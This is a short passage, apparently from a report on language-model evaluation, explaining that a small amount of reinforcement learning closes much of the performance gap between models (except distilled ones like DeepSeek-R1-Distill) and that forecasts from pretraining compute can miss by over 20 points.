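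The gap almost disappeared, except for models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's outputs. Since the base model also received reinforcement learning, the result suggests that a small amount of it can produce much of the same gain as the original training, at least in the models tested, most of which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. It doesn't show that the original training was useless. For these models, a forecast from pretraining compute could miss by more than 20 points depending on whether the developer had included reinforcement learning.
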